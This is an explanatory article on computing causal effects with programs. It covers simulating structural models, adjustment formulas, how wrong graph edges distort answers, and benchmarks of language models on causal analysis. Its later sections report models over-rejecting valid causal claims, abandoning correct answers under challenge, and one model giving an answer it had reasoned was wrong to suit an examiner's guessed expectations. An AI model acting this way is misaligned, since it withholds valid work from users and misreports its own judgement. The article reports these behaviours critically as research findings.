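Each noise term averages 0 and has a variance of 1. To find the average score if every patient got the same dose, the program takes four steps:

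1. Sort the variables so that causes come first. A graph without loops always has such an order.
2. Replace the equation of the variable acted on with the chosen value.
3. Draw the noise for one simulated patient and evaluate the equations in order.
4. Repeat for many patients and average the outcome.

```
function average(model, do, outcome, runs):
    order = sort(model.variables, causes first)
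    total = 0
    repeat runs times:
        value = {}
        for v in order:
            if v in do: value[v] = do[v]
            else:       value[v] = model.equation[v](value) + noise(v)
        total = total + value[outcome]
    return total / runs
```

Here `do` lists the variables that someone sets from outside, such as dose = 10. The table follows three simulated patients through the loop.

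| Patient | Noise terms | Severity | Dose the doctor chooses | Recovery at that dose | Recovery, do(dose = 10) | Recovery, do(dose = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, 2 | 6 | 11 | 48.5 | 47 | 50 |
| B | −1, 1, −1 | 4 | 9 | 52.5 | 54 | 57 |
| C | 0, 0, −1 | 5 | 10 | 49 | 49 | 52 |
| Average | | | | 50 | 50 | 53 |

Raising everyone's dose from 10 to 12 adds 3 points. In the records, however, patients whose doctors chose a dose of 12 score 49 on average, and those whose doctors chose 10 score 50, because doctors give the higher dose to sicker patients.

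The table gives the exact answers because its three noise draws happen to average zero. Random draws would give approximate answers. With 10,000 simulated patients, each average has a standard error of about 0.05 points, and the difference between the averages of two separate simulations has a standard error of about 0.07 points. Reusing the same noise for both doses, as the table does, removes the error in the difference here because every patient gains exactly 3 points.

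### Estimating an effect from a graph and records

Usually nobody knows the equations, so the program works like Pearl's engine. It uses the graph to look for a formula that contains only recorded variables, estimates its value from the records, and reports how uncertain the estimate is.

In the yes-or-no version of the drug example, the back-door formula gave a benefit of 14 percentage points. Suppose the records cover 1,000 patients, with the same shares of severe and treated cases as before. The program can estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws 1,000 patients at random from the records, allowing repeats, recalculates the effect, and does this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results would run from about 7 to 21 points.

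Finding a formula gets harder when something important is missing from the records. Suppose nobody recorded wealth, which affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. No set of recorded variables then passes the back-door test. But if the drug works only through bacterial load, and wealth does not affect the load directly, another formula works, known as the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>m</sub> P(m | x) Σ<sub>x′</sub> P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

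Here m is the bacterial load. The first factor is the drug's effect on the load, which is unconfounded. The inner sum is the load's effect on recovery, adjusted for treatment to block the path through wealth.

Another common way to estimate an effect is to use an instrument, a variable that changes who gets treated and affects the outcome in no other way. For example, a delivery delay that leaves some wards without the drug might be an instrument. An instrument alone does not determine the average effect over all patients. If the delay never makes anyone more likely to get the drug, it gives the average effect for the patients whose treatment it changed, who may respond differently from the rest.

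A program can use the ID algorithm instead of relying on a list of known tricks. The algorithm either finds a formula for the effect of an intervention or shows that none exists. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a benchmark for models that analyse data, describes the algorithm and uses two open-source packages, DoWhy and y0, to decide which of its questions have an answer.

### What would have happened to one patient

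Patient A had a severity of 6, a dose of 11 and a score of 48.5. To find what her score would have been at a dose of 12, the program first infers her noise term. The recovery equation without noise gives 60 + 16.5 − 30 = 46.5, so her noise term was 2. The program then sets the dose to 12 and recomputes with the same noise term, which gives 60 + 18 − 30 + 2 = 50.

With yes-or-no outcomes, a patient's record does not determine the noise terms. Suppose a patient with a mild case took the drug and recovered, and we want to know whether she would have recovered without it. Of the mild cases, 80% recover with the drug and 70% without it. If the drug never prevents a recovery, the chance that she would have recovered anyway is 70/80, or 87.5%. If it saves some patients and prevents the recovery of others, the chance could be as low as 62.5%. Both assumptions give the same recovery rates in every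 experiment, so a program should return the range or state which assumption it made. Leban and colleagues check separately whether a counterfactual can be determined, because a graph that is enough to determine the average effect may not be enough for a counterfactual.

### Reasons to use a program

A program avoids arithmetic slips and can report how much error the random draws cause, and the same starting seed gives the same draws every time. Each simulated patient needs one evaluation per variable, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of patients and variables. On Munin1, which has 186 variables, 10,000 patients take 1.86 million evaluations, which a laptop can do in seconds but no language model could write out. A doctor can also open the script, see that it adjusts for severity, and print the value of any variable at any step.

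The result of a computation on columns of numbers also doesn't depend on the columns' names. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, gave three models data on a drink and its effect on health, and changed only the brand name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the drink as beneficial when it was named HealthPlus and harmful when it was named UltraSugar, regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified it as beneficial every time.

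### Scores with and without code

Du and colleagues also measured how much code helps. They simulated 75 datasets with known causal structures, covering 15 classic traps such as a hidden common cause or a badly chosen control. Ten models answered questions about the datasets in two ways, directly from the raw rows and by writing code and interpreting its output. GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The easiest version of a question names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, and the hardest gives no hints. The table shows the percentage of available points for eight of the models.

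| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, code | Hardest, direct | Hardest, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 | 17.8 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 32.4 | 36.1 | 16.4 | 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 29.4 | 8.3 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 | 7.7 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 31.8 | 8.2 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 12.9 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
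| Mistral 7B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

Contrary to the paper's overview, code did not improve scores on every task. It helped the stronger models but hurt the two weakest in the table, which often wrote scripts that failed to run. When allowed to debug once, those two scored about as well as they had when answering directly. GPT-4.1 gained most on confounding, from 17 to 47, but its mediation score fell from 53 to 49.

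All ten models are at least a generation old. But o4-mini lost more than half the points even when it could run code, so most of its errors came from something other than arithmetic.

### The choice of design and controls

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni and colleagues, 2026) separates the plan of an analysis from its result. Its 174 questions come from published research, most of it in political science, and from textbooks. For each question, GPT-5.3 had a real dataset and a Python environment. It had to name the research design, treatment, outcome, controls and exact effect in question, and then estimate that effect.

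GPT-5.3 chose the right broad design for 81.0% of the questions but got every part of the plan right for only 37.9%. The last column of the table below gives the typical error of its estimates relative to the reference analysis. The table omits one randomised trial, which GPT-5.3 analysed correctly.

| Design | Questions | Right design | Whole plan right | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
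| Compare changes over time in treated and untreated groups | 67 | 94.0% | 59.7% | 9.7% |
| Compare cases just above and below a cutoff | 44 | 95.5% | 11.4% | 21.0% |
| Use an instrument | 22 | 86.4% | 36.4% | 50.1% |
| Adjust for recorded variables | 40 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% |
| All | 174 | 81.0% | 37.9% | 13.5% |

Missing controls were the most common fault, in 42 of the 108 faulty plans, and 10 plans included controls that did not belong. For two questions on whether quotas for women in parliament change health spending, GPT-5.3 used no controls, while the reference analysis adjusts for five earlier characteristics of each country, such as aid and trade. In a study of how having sisters shapes men's views on gender roles, the instrument is the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random. GPT-5.3 missed this instrument and compared men with more and fewer sisters.

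The 37.9% probably understates the quality of the planning. In 28 of the 44 cutoff questions, GPT-5.3 chose the right design but called the effect a "local average treatment effect" where the answer key has "conditional average treatment effect". Many economists use the first name for the effect at a cutoff, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. If those 28 plans had no other fault, accepting either name would raise the share of fully correct plans to 54%.

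The 40% for adjustment also comes from one source. All 24 wrong designs in that group concern a single textbook dataset on home visits to infants, which GPT-5.3 treated as a randomised trial. The data came from a real randomised trial, but researchers later removed some families to create confounding. The model may have recognised the original study.

The estimates were more reliable than the plans. Their confidence intervals overlapped the reference intervals for 89.1% of the questions, and only two of the 174 were significant in the opposite direction. A weak plan can produce an estimate close to the correct one when confounding is mild, as the 4.0% error for the adjustment questions suggests. Hospital staff would not know in advance whether their confounding was mild, which is a reason to review the list of controls even when the estimate looks plausible.

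### Knowing when there is no answer

Published studies seldom include questions that can't be answered from the data, because researchers rarely publish such questions. Leban and colleagues therefore generate their own. A program draws a causal graph and equations, a language model turns the graph into a story about, say, irrigation and soil erosion, and the program produces the data. If the graph allows no formula for the effect, the correct response is to decline to answer. Twelve models, working with a command line and the usual statistical software, took two exams three times each, one of 100 tasks modelled on real research and a harder one of 200.

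The models rarely misread the graph: Leban and colleagues found only three failures to reconstruct it among 10,800 graded answers. Each story describes its graph faithfully, however, so the models only had to read the graph, not discover it. Crashes and missing files made up only 5% of all failures. Of the rest, about half were materially wrong numerical answers, and somewhat fewer were errors of reasoning.

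Most of the reasoning errors (59%) were claims that an effect could be computed when it could not, and 502 of these 796 errors came from graphs built around an instrument. The models treated the instrument as enough to compute the average effect over everyone. In one such case, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, correctly worked out that the instrument gives only a local effect, but still answered that the average effect could be computed, guessing that the question came from a course with simpler expectations. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the same answer by assuming linear effects, which the story never mentions.

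Models also declined to answer questions that had answers (19% of the reasoning errors), mostly where the front-door formula applies. They identified the unrecorded common cause but did not go on to apply the formula.

Among the questions in the first exam that had no answer or that the model declined, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged whether an answer existed on 96%, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.8, 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 34% for Kimi K3. The other models recovered the graph almost every time, and the answer key came from DoWhy and y0, so a simple script that passed the recovered graph to one of those packages should have prevented most of their errors.

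### Intervals that are too narrow

The largest group of numerical errors was in uncertainty estimates. Across both exams and all twelve models, the 95% intervals for causal effects contained the true value 39% of the time instead of 95%. Nearly all the failing scripts used standard methods such as the bootstrap.

Many of the datasets replace an important variable with several noisy measurements of it and give its true values for only a few rows. If a script fills in the missing values once and then treats them as real measurements, its interval will be too narrow however many times it resamples. Noise can also shift the estimate, which resampling does not reveal.

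Leban and colleagues conclude that three-quarters of the intervals that missed the true effect were centered in about the right place but too narrow. This conclusion depends on a generous measure, which divides the error by one plus the size of the true effect and so makes errors on small effects look tiny. In one task the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. By their measure that estimate is off by about 9% and counts as acceptable, though it misses most of the effect. An error of that size would be serious for a hospital, where a drug might raise recovery by a few percentage points.

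The hospital can test the script on simulated records before using it. It can generate the records from equations like those above, with the same kind of measurement noise as its own data, and count how often the script's interval contains the effect used in the simulation.

### Asking a model to write the equations

A program can only simulate an action if someone supplies the equations. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tested whether language models can infer these equations from experiments. Each puzzle shows tables of yes-or-no variables under several interventions, and the model must write a logical rule for each variable, such as "Y is the opposite of R". A program then holds the variables acted on at their set values, computes the others from the rules in causal order, and compares every cell with the table. It does the same for interventions the model has not seen. The models could not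 run code while they worked.

On the 250 puzzles that hide the causal order, these were the shares solved:

| Method | Rules fit all the tables shown | Rules also fit all the unseen interventions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.4% | 12.0% |
| Program that searches for rules directly | 90.0% | 53.6% |
| Program that proposes a graph, then fits rules | 99.6% | 62.0% |

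GPT-5.4's graphs looked much better than its rules. Its F1 on the edges was 0.891, but it found every variable's exact parents in only 28.0% of the puzzles, and one missing parent is enough to make a rule fail under some intervention. When a model did get all the parents right, its rules usually worked, so finding the graph was again harder than writing the rules.

Replay is a good filter for the equations a model proposes for the hospital, because rules that contradict the records can be sent straight back for correction. Rules that match the records may still be wrong, since different rules can fit the same tables. The program that fitted nearly all the tables still failed on at least one unseen intervention in more than a third of the puzzles.

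### Where the coefficients come from

Numerical equations also need coefficients, such as the 1.5 and −5 in the recovery equation. If the hospital has recorded every common cause and the equations are linear, a regression of recovery on dose and severity estimates both coefficients. Without data, the hospital could get estimates from published trials, experts or a language model.

In *Linear-LLM-SCM*, Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the correct graph for each of seven published networks, along with the variables' descriptions, units and ranges but no data, and asked for a linear equation for each variable. They ran each combination of model and network 25 times and compared the coefficients with those researchers had estimated from real data.

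None of the four models was consistently accurate. On a scaled measure of error, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did best on three graphs. GPT-5.4's error on a food-security network was 0.11, compared with 0.45 for Llama 3.1 8B, but its error on a vocabulary network was 1.76, the lowest of the four models. The three larger models also gave different coefficients from run to run, even at the setting meant to make answers most repeatable. Llama 3.1 8B's coefficients varied less but were less accurate.

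Adding one false edge to a network about household spending generally made the coefficients worse for three models, though GPT-5.4's error fell from 1.96 to as low as 0.90. Changing the units in another network from micromoles to nanomoles sometimes improved the answers. Neither change should help a model that knows the effect sizes. Yamaoka and colleagues warn against using such estimates for clinical decisions.

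A guessed coefficient can still be useful if the program shows how much the answer depends on it. In the example, the effect of raising the dose depends only on the drug's coefficient, 1.5. If experts would accept anything from 0.5 to 2.5, two extra units of the drug add between 1 and 5 points. The effect of severity depends on all three coefficients. One extra point of severity lowers the score by 5 directly and raises the dose by 2, which adds back 3, for a net loss of 2 points. If the drug's coefficient were above 2.5, the loss would become a gain. The program can find such thresholds by rerunning the simulation over the plausible range, and the hospital can use them to decide which coefficient is worth measuring.

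### Code for the fixed parts, data for the rest

Some quantities follow strict rules and others vary by chance. When a nurse gives a dose, the pharmacy's stock falls by exactly that amount, but the patient's recovery is uncertain. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans for simulated businesses and treats the two kinds of quantity differently.

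For the fixed part, a language model reads the documentation and writes small functions, such as one that checks whether the business can afford a purchase. A program compares the functions' predictions with recorded events, and the model corrects one function at a time. The program keeps a correction only if it also improves predictions on a separate set of events. In an amusement-park game, this raised accuracy from 85.9% to 94.5% in predicting which actions the game allows.

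For the uncertain part, the language model orders the variables and proposes several causal graphs. A program then changes edges at random and looks for the graph with the best score:

score = average fit per record − penalty for edges + weight × log(prior)

The prior is the probability that the language model outputs "yes" when asked whether the graph agrees with the documentation. Small neural networks, fitted to the records, then estimate how each variable depends on its parents. The score averages the fit over the records, so adding records does not reduce the prior's influence, as it would in a Bayesian score. To get the same effect, whoever runs the search would have to lower the prior's weight by hand as data accumulate.

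Lymperopoulos and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, by letting a planner use it to run each business for 50 days. In the amusement park, 95% of the runs avoided bankruptcy, compared with 29% when the system predicted each uncertain variable separately. In a coffee shop, they compared the final budgets of four versions:

| How the uncertain variables depend on each other | Budget after 50 days |
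|---|---|
| Graph from the language model, improved with data | 9,951 ± 820 |
| No dependence between them | 4,853 ± 3,689 |
| Random graph, improved with data but without the language model | 1,670 ± 1,475 |
| Chain in random order | 988 ± 698 |

The language model's first graph left the milk inventory unconnected. The search through the data found that satisfied customers bring in more customers on the same day, which the documentation does not mention. It also added a false edge between the coffee and milk inventories, which did little visible harm. But the two versions with random graphs ended with less money than the version that ignored the connections.

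## What a wrong edge does to the computed answer

A program computes whatever effect follows from the graph it receives, and the arithmetic can't show whether the graph is right. In the three cases below, the code is correct and the probabilities are exact, but the graph is wrong.

### Severity pointing the wrong way

Suppose the hospital's patients divide like this:

| | Mild cases | Severe cases |
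|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 50% | 50% |
| Share given the drug | 20% | 80% |
| Recover without the drug | 80% | 30% |
| Recover with the drug | 90% | 40% |

The drug adds 10 points in both groups, so its true effect is +0.10. Now suppose a model proposes drug → severity instead of severity → drug. The program then skips the adjustment and compares the raw recovery rates:

- Treated patients are 80% severe cases, so 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.50 recover.
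- Untreated patients are 20% severe cases, so 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.70 recover.

The program computes an effect of −0.20. At present, 600 of every 1,000 patients recover. If the hospital relied on this result and withdrew the drug, 550 would recover. If it gave everyone the drug, 650 would recover.

More records only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. With 1,000 patients the 95% interval runs from about −0.26 to −0.14, and with a million it lies within about 0.002 of −0.20. Neural networks that estimate effects have the same weakness. *Use What You Know* (2026) describes a network that takes a partial graph along with the data. When the data could not determine an arrow's direction and the graph had it wrong, the network's estimate was also wrong.

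If the program adjusts only when it finds a back-door path, leaving out either of the arrows from severity also produces −0.20. *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (Hu and van der Pas, 2025) describes a more cautious criterion from 2011, which adjusts for every variable that causes the treatment, the outcome or both. With that criterion, the program would still adjust for severity when one of its two arrows is missing, and would return +0.10.

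### A mediator taken for a common cause

In the second case, the drug works only by lowering bacterial load. It raises the chance of a low load from 20% to 80%, and a low load raises the chance of recovery from 30% to 70%. With the drug, 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of patients recover, and without it, 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38% recover, so the true effect is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24.

If the model reverses the first arrow, bacterial load becomes a common cause of treatment and recovery, and the program adjusts for it. Whether or not they took the drug, 70% of patients with a low load recover, compared with 30% of the others. The program therefore reports an effect of exactly 0, although the drug helps about one patient in four.

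The schema's date check would catch both reversals, but only if the dates are right. For example, the hospital's severity column might hold the worst score of the whole stay, which can reflect the patient's condition after the drug was given. If that column were declared a day-0 variable, the check would miss the error.

### An indirect influence entered as a direct one

The third case uses linear effects. One extra unit of dose lowers the bacterial load by 0.5 units, and each unit of reduction raises the recovery score by 0.8 points, so the total effect of the dose is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A model adds a direct edge from dose to recovery, and someone gives it the coefficient 0.4, perhaps from a trial that measured the total effect. The program adds the effects along the two routes and reports 0.8, twice the true effect.

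It is easy to mistake an indirect influence for an edge. Vashishtha and colleagues showed that even a perfect expert will do so when asked about one pair of variables at a time. The resulting error grows quickly with the length of the chain. If every indirect pair gets an edge that carries its total effect, each subset of the variables in between forms a separate route, and every route contributes the full effect. The computed answer is four times the true effect in a chain of four variables and 32 times the true effect in a chain of seven.

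The total doubles only when the coefficients come from outside the records, as when Yamaoka and colleagues asked models to supply them. A program that regresses recovery on dose and load together would estimate a coefficient of about 0 for the false edge, and the total would stay at 0.4.

### Extra arrows and missing arrows

A false edge can be harmless. Suppose the proposed graph has two false edges, one from day of admission to getting the drug and one from day of admission to recovery. The program now splits the patients by severity and by weekday or weekend. The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in each of the four groups, so the weighted average is still 0.10.

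Peters and Bühlmann (2013) proved in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* that a loop-free graph containing every true arrow gives the correct effect for every pair of variables, however many false arrows it also contains. An extra arrow into the drug cannot come from anything the drug affects, because that would close a loop. So the program may adjust for irrelevant variables, but never for a mediator. The theorem assumes that every variable is on the list and in the records.

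Peters and Bühlmann's structural intervention distance counts the ordered pairs of variables for which a graph gives a wrong effect. In their five-variable example, adding one false edge makes none of the 20 effects wrong and reversing one edge makes eight wrong, although the usual edit distance counts each change as one error. They compute a variable's effects by adjusting for the variables with arrows into it, and reversing an edge changes that set only for the two variables at its ends. Each variable in a graph of n variables has n−1 effects, so one wrong edge can make at most 2(n−1) effects wrong, which is eight in the example.

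*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* shows that, when a language model serves as the expert, graphs needing similar numbers of edits can give very different numbers of wrong effects. On one network, with 10,000 records, the graph included every true edge, but half of its edges were false. It needed eight edits and gave no wrong effects. On another network, with 1,000 records, 79% of the graph's edges were right, but more than half of the true edges were missing. It needed ten edits and gave 52 wrong effects.

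So the many false edges that Kumar and colleagues found are less worrying for effects estimated from records than the low precision suggests, provided the true edges are present and point the right way. They can still make estimation harder, because adjusting for ten irrelevant yes-or-no variables would split 1,000 patients into 1,024 groups, most of them with nobody to compare.

The source of the numbers also determines which errors do damage:

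| Error in the graph | Effect estimated from records | Effect simulated from supplied coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Severity → drug missing | can be wrong (−0.20 for +0.10) | correct, because do(drug) cuts that arrow anyway |
| Severity → drug reversed | wrong (−0.20 for +0.10) | wrong, because it adds a route that does not exist |
| Drug → load reversed | wrong (0 for 0.24) | wrong, because the only route disappears |
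| False direct edge drug → recovery | correct, perhaps less precise | wrong (0.8 for 0.4) |

Whether a wrong edge matters also depends on the question. If the hospital only wants to know how many treated patients recover, the answer is 50% under any graph, since it can count them. If it wants the drug's direct effect, say for patients whose bacteria resist it, the false edge in the last row matters even when the total effect is right.

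*Iterative Identification Closure* (2026) tests a method for deciding which effects can be computed in a linear model, using random six-variable graphs with deliberate errors. Overlooking a tenth of the hidden common causes led to the most mistakes, with 3.5% of the effects that the method declared computable not being so. That is nearly half the 7.5% error rate that would result from declaring every effect computable. Missing or extra arrows between recorded variables made at most 1.1% of the declarations wrong.

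Adding a hidden influence that doesn't exist mostly makes the computed answer less precise. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) gives an example with two instruments, where the correct graph puts the effect between 0.01 and 0.41. Adding two false arrows from the instruments to the outcome widened the range, which then ran from −0.35 to 0.67. The wider range still contains the correct one, but it also includes zero, so a hospital could no longer tell whether the treatment helps.

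### Evidence from graphs that models drew

Researchers do not seem to have documented a real decision that went wrong because a language model drew the causal graph. This is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because an organisation that made one might never trace it to the graph and would have little reason to publish it.

The closest example is a case study in *Causal DAG Summarization (Full Version)* (2025), where GPT-4 added 33 edges that were not in the original graph. The paper warns that such edges can make estimates less accurate. This is compatible with Peters and Bühlmann's theorem, because the theorem does not account for the limits of finite data. The paper proposes merging variables into a five-node summary, because a user may not manage to check 28 edges one by one. But a summary that put severity and bacterial load in one node would hide the distinction that the first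 two cases depend on.

In simulations, losing or reversing true edges is worse than adding false ones. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), a method that uses a causal graph to divide a prediction among its inputs, lost much of its accuracy when the graph had missing or reversed edges but hardly any when it had spurious ones. In the simulated pregnancy study mentioned earlier, pruning a model's graph also made its causal conclusions worse.

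### Checking the edges that move the answer

A hospital's causal graph with 12 variables has 66 pairs of variables to check, and few doctors will review them all carefully. A program can find the pairs that matter for a given question by changing one pair at a time, rerunning the analysis and listing the changes that alter the answer. Each pair can have an arrow in either direction or no arrow, so there are two alternatives to the proposed choice for each pair and at most 132 reruns.

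In a graph with the arrows severity → drug → load → recovery and severity → recovery, removing any one of the four arrows changes the computed effect of the drug on recovery. Reversing any arrow that can be reversed without creating a loop also changes it. Adding drug → recovery or severity → load does not. The false edge from the drug to sleep, which passed every check in the schema, doesn't change it either, so reviewing that edge can wait until someone asks how to improve patients' sleep.

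In the first case the list would contain the severity–drug pair, and in the second the drug–load pair. In the third, deleting the direct edge would cut the answer from 0.8 to 0.4, so that edge would be on the list too. The procedure cannot flag a variable that nobody declared, and it can miss two errors that change the answer only when both are present.

*Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) also chooses which pairs of variables to ask an expert about, and allows for the expert being wrong. It picks questions that narrow down the whole graph, which makes sense for research, but most of them would be wasted on a single treatment decision.

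The program could also print the same list as a label on the answer, such as "+0.10, relies on severity → drug (proposed by a model, not yet approved)", taking the text in parentheses from the schema's status field. This would extend the traceability that Zheng and colleagues want for the graph to the answer. The label also has to cover absent arrows, because a missing arrow produced the same −0.20 as a reversed one.

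### A range over plausible graphs

If nobody can settle an arrow's direction, the program can compute the effect under each graph that fits the data. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2009) develops this method for Markov equivalence classes. If every graph in the class gives a positive effect, the effect is positive. The smallest absolute value among the computed effects is a lower bound on the size of the effect.

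In the severity case, all three pairs are connected, and the six possible graphs give three different answers:

| Graphs | Effect of the drug on recovery |
|---|---|
| Severity before drug, drug before recovery | +0.10 |
| Drug before the other two, in either order | −0.20 |
| Recovery before drug, with severity anywhere | 0 |

The range from −0.20 to +0.10 contains the true effect but leaves its sign open, which is all that can be learned from the records alone. If we also know that severity comes first and recovery last, only +0.10 remains. For the bacterial load case, the possible answers are 0.24 and 0. *Minimal enumeration of all possible total effects in a Markov equivalence class* (2020) gives an example in which a single class allows effects of 3, 2, 1.8 and 0, so most of the possible effects can be positive without ruling out that the treatment has no effect.

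Hu and van der Pas compute the probability that an adjustment set is valid by adding up the probabilities of the graphs in which it is. They take the connected pairs as known and assume beforehand only that the treatment precedes the outcome. In the hospital triangle, this leaves three equally likely orders, since the data cannot separate them. Adjusting for nothing is valid in two of the three and adjusting for severity in one, so the method would favour adjusting for nothing, which gives −0.20. Knowing that severity comes first would reverse that choice. The probabilities are correct under the method's assumptions, but they should not replace asking a doctor whether severity comes first.

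*CausalGuard* (2026) averages over graphs that a language model helps to propose. A program prunes the graphs with independence tests, weights them by their fit and the model's edge probabilities, and builds an interval around the weighted average. The interval has guaranteed coverage of that average, but it covers the true effect only if the weight concentrates on graphs that lead to a valid adjustment. If a model gave 80% to the wrong direction in the severity case, the average would be 0.8 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × 0.10 = −0.14, which is not the answer under either graph. *CausalGuard* avoids this error by assuming that covariates precede the treatment unless someone marks them otherwise, so here too the order of events determines the edge's direction.

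### A common cause that nobody recorded

No range over the listed variables allows for one that is missing from the list. In a sensitivity analysis, the hospital instead works out how strong an unrecorded common cause would have to be to overturn the result. For a yes-or-no cause such as wealth, a simple version is

bias = (effect of wealth on recovery) × (share wealthy among the treated − share wealthy among the untreated)

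where both factors compare patients of equal severity. It assumes that wealth has the same effect with and without the drug.

The formula reproduces the first case. Being a severe case lowers the chance of recovery by 0.5, and severe cases are 80% of the treated and 20% of the untreated, a difference of 0.6. Ignoring severity therefore adds a bias of −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.30, which turns a true effect of +0.10 into an estimate of −0.20.

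After the program adjusts for severity, a hidden cause would need to be a third as strong to eliminate the remaining +0.10. For example, if wealth raised the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, wealthy patients would have to make up 75% of the treated and 25% of the untreated. Doctors can judge whether that is believable far more easily than they can judge whether hidden common causes exist. This analysis would not have helped with the other two cases, because neither error involves a hidden cause.

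### Tests that try to break the estimate

Refutation tests change the data or the analysis in a way that has a predictable result. DoWhy, the package that checks identification in Leban and colleagues' benchmark, offers several. One replaces the treatment with random labels, and the estimated effect should then be close to zero. Another adds a random variable as a supposed common cause, which should barely change the estimate. A third repeats the analysis on part of the data.

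The wrong answer of −0.20 passes all three tests. Random labels give an effect near 0, and the estimate stays at −0.20 after adding a random variable or using a random half of the patients. These tests are good at exposing faulty code and unstable estimates, but they don't detect a program that correctly computes the wrong quantity.

Testing the independences that a graph implies catches missing arrows better than reversed ones. A graph without severity → drug implies that severity and the drug are unrelated, but doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. A graph without severity → recovery implies that treated patients recover equally often whatever their severity, but the rates are 90% and 40%. A few dozen records would reveal either mistake. If an arrow in this graph is reversed instead, the graph implies no independence to test, because every pair is still connected. The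 test also misses a reversed mediator, because the chain and the fork imply the same independence.

Two further checks can catch some of the remaining errors. First, the hospital can estimate the drug's "effect" on something that happened before it was given, such as severity on admission. In the raw records, the drug seems to raise the share of severe cases by 60 percentage points. The drug can't have changed severity on admission, so the groups must have differed from the start. Second, a program can compare supplied coefficients with the records. The model in the third case predicts that recovery rises by 0.8 per unit of dose, but if nothing confounds the dose, the records will show 0.4.

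### When the program should refuse

If the graph allows no formula for an effect, the program should decline to give a value. Code does this reliably, but most of the models that Leban and colleagues tested often gave an answer anyway. When they ran three models ten times each on the same tasks, GPT-6 Astra gave nearly the same results each time, but GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B often passed a task on one attempt and failed it on another.

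The program refuses to compute an effect only if the graph shows that it can't be computed. If the model that drew the graph left out wealth, the program will find a formula and use it. People may also be tempted to choose a graph because it permits an answer. Akbari, Jamshidi and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Effect Identification in Uncertain Causal Networks*, attach a probability to each edge and search for the most plausible graph in which the effect is computable. That is useful as long as the graph's plausibility is reported with the answer. If the doctors think it 70% likely that wealth confounds the result, the best computable graph may be one they consider 30% likely, and the hospital should see that figure next to the estimate.

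### Do models hold back on their own?

People also ask models causal questions directly, without a program in between that could reject the question. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,147 cases to test what models do when the evidence is too weak. It counts a refusal as informed only if the model names the specific threat, states what information would settle the matter, and withholds its endorsement until someone supplies that information, so "more research is needed" does not qualify.

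Some models reject too many valid causal claims. On 100 cases, split evenly between valid claims and traps, GPT-5.2 rejected every trap and accepted 90% of the valid claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected every trap but accepted only 60% of the valid claims. Claude Haiku 3.5 accepted 40%, so the hospital would have lost most of its valid findings by relying on it.

Geng and colleagues then challenged the models' answers on 304 other cases:

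| Model | Right at the end | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 87.2% | 61.8% | 100.0% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.5% | 87.8% | 64.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61.5% | 98.0% | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.3% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 75.2% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 20.7% | 81.6% | 5.4% | 75.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected all of its few wrong answers but also abandoned three-quarters of its right ones, so it did far worse after the challenge. GPT-3.5 finished highest mainly because it started with so many wrong answers to correct. Only GPT-5.2 both started well and clearly tended to drop wrong answers and keep right ones. All of these models are at least a generation old.

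In another test, five older models named the flaw in 77% to 91% of 1,000 cases, but in about half of all cases the final answer did not follow from the diagnosis. That failure rate is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's own result that Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted a tempting false claim in only 1.5% of 1,360 cases. The stricter test may also count as failures answers that reject the claim without properly withholding judgement. Either way, a model can give a warning and still reach a conclusion that does not take it into account.

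Newer models show a related problem. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on six findings about companies that had adopted AI, such as 15% lower labour costs. None of the findings could establish a cause. One prompt asked for an academic examination of the causal relationships, and the other asked for advice to present at a management meeting. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder or reverse causation.

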